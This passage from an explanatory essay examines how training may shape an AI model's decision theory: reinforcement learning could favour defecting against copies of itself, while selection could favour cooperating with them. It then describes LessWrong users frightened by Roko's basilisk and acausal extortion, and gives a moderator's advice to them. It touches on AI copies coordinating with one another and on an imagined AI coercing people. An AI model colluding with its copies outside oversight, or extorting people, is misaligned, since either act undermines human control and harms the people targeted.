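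Training may also affect which decision theory a model follows. Anthropic mentions an argument that reinforcement learning favours CDT, because many of its methods reinforce actions that cause high reward. If a model plays Kundu and colleagues' dilemma against copies of itself that currently cooperate with probability r, cooperating earns 2r on average and defecting earns 1 + 2r. A method that compares the two acts while holding the copies' behaviour fixed will reinforce defecting, until the model and its copies all defect and earn 1 each.

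Training would have the opposite effect if developers made many versions of a model, let each version play only against copies of itself, and made new copies in proportion to the points won. Cooperating versions would earn 2 points and defecting versions 1, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors would double every round. Starting from 1% of the population, cooperators would be a majority after seven rounds. Oesterheld describes a planet where evolution works like this, and notes that even a causal theorist can see that superrational agents would prosper there. The selection is entirely causal, because the agents meet and their winnings determine how many successors they have.

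The tests of Anthropic's models found that agreement with EDT rose with understanding, which the argument about reinforcement learning alone would not suggest. The effect of reinforcement learning may be weak, or the models' training text may outweigh it. Either way, an AI that reasons acausally could have learned to do so through ordinary causes.

### Readers who fear an imagined counterparty

Imagining a distant agent can affect people whether or not the agent exists. About once a month, LessWrong's moderators come across a new user who is worried about Roko's basilisk or some other form of acausal extortion. When the user posts about it, others explain why there is no need to worry, and the user then asks about a special case that the explanations didn't cover. According to one moderator, no explanation seems to satisfy these people for long, because they keep wondering whether they have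 misunderstood something that leaves them at risk.

The people who write to the moderators are truly distressed, but their distress isn't evidence that anyone is threatening them. They read about an idea, thought about it repeatedly and became frightened, and this would have happened even if the AI they imagine could never exist. The fear doesn't seem to turn them into followers of that AI, since they ask for reassurance. The moderators hear only from people who are worried enough to write, so it's unclear from their account how common the reaction is. One moderator knows roughly a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously and live with the idea calmly.

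The moderator suspects that many of the worried users are caught in a loop of anxiety that further argument prolongs. The moderator advises them to stop looking for a final refutation, find something else absorbing to think about, get enough sleep and exercise, and talk to a friend in person. For anyone whose fear persists, the moderator recommends seeing a therapist.
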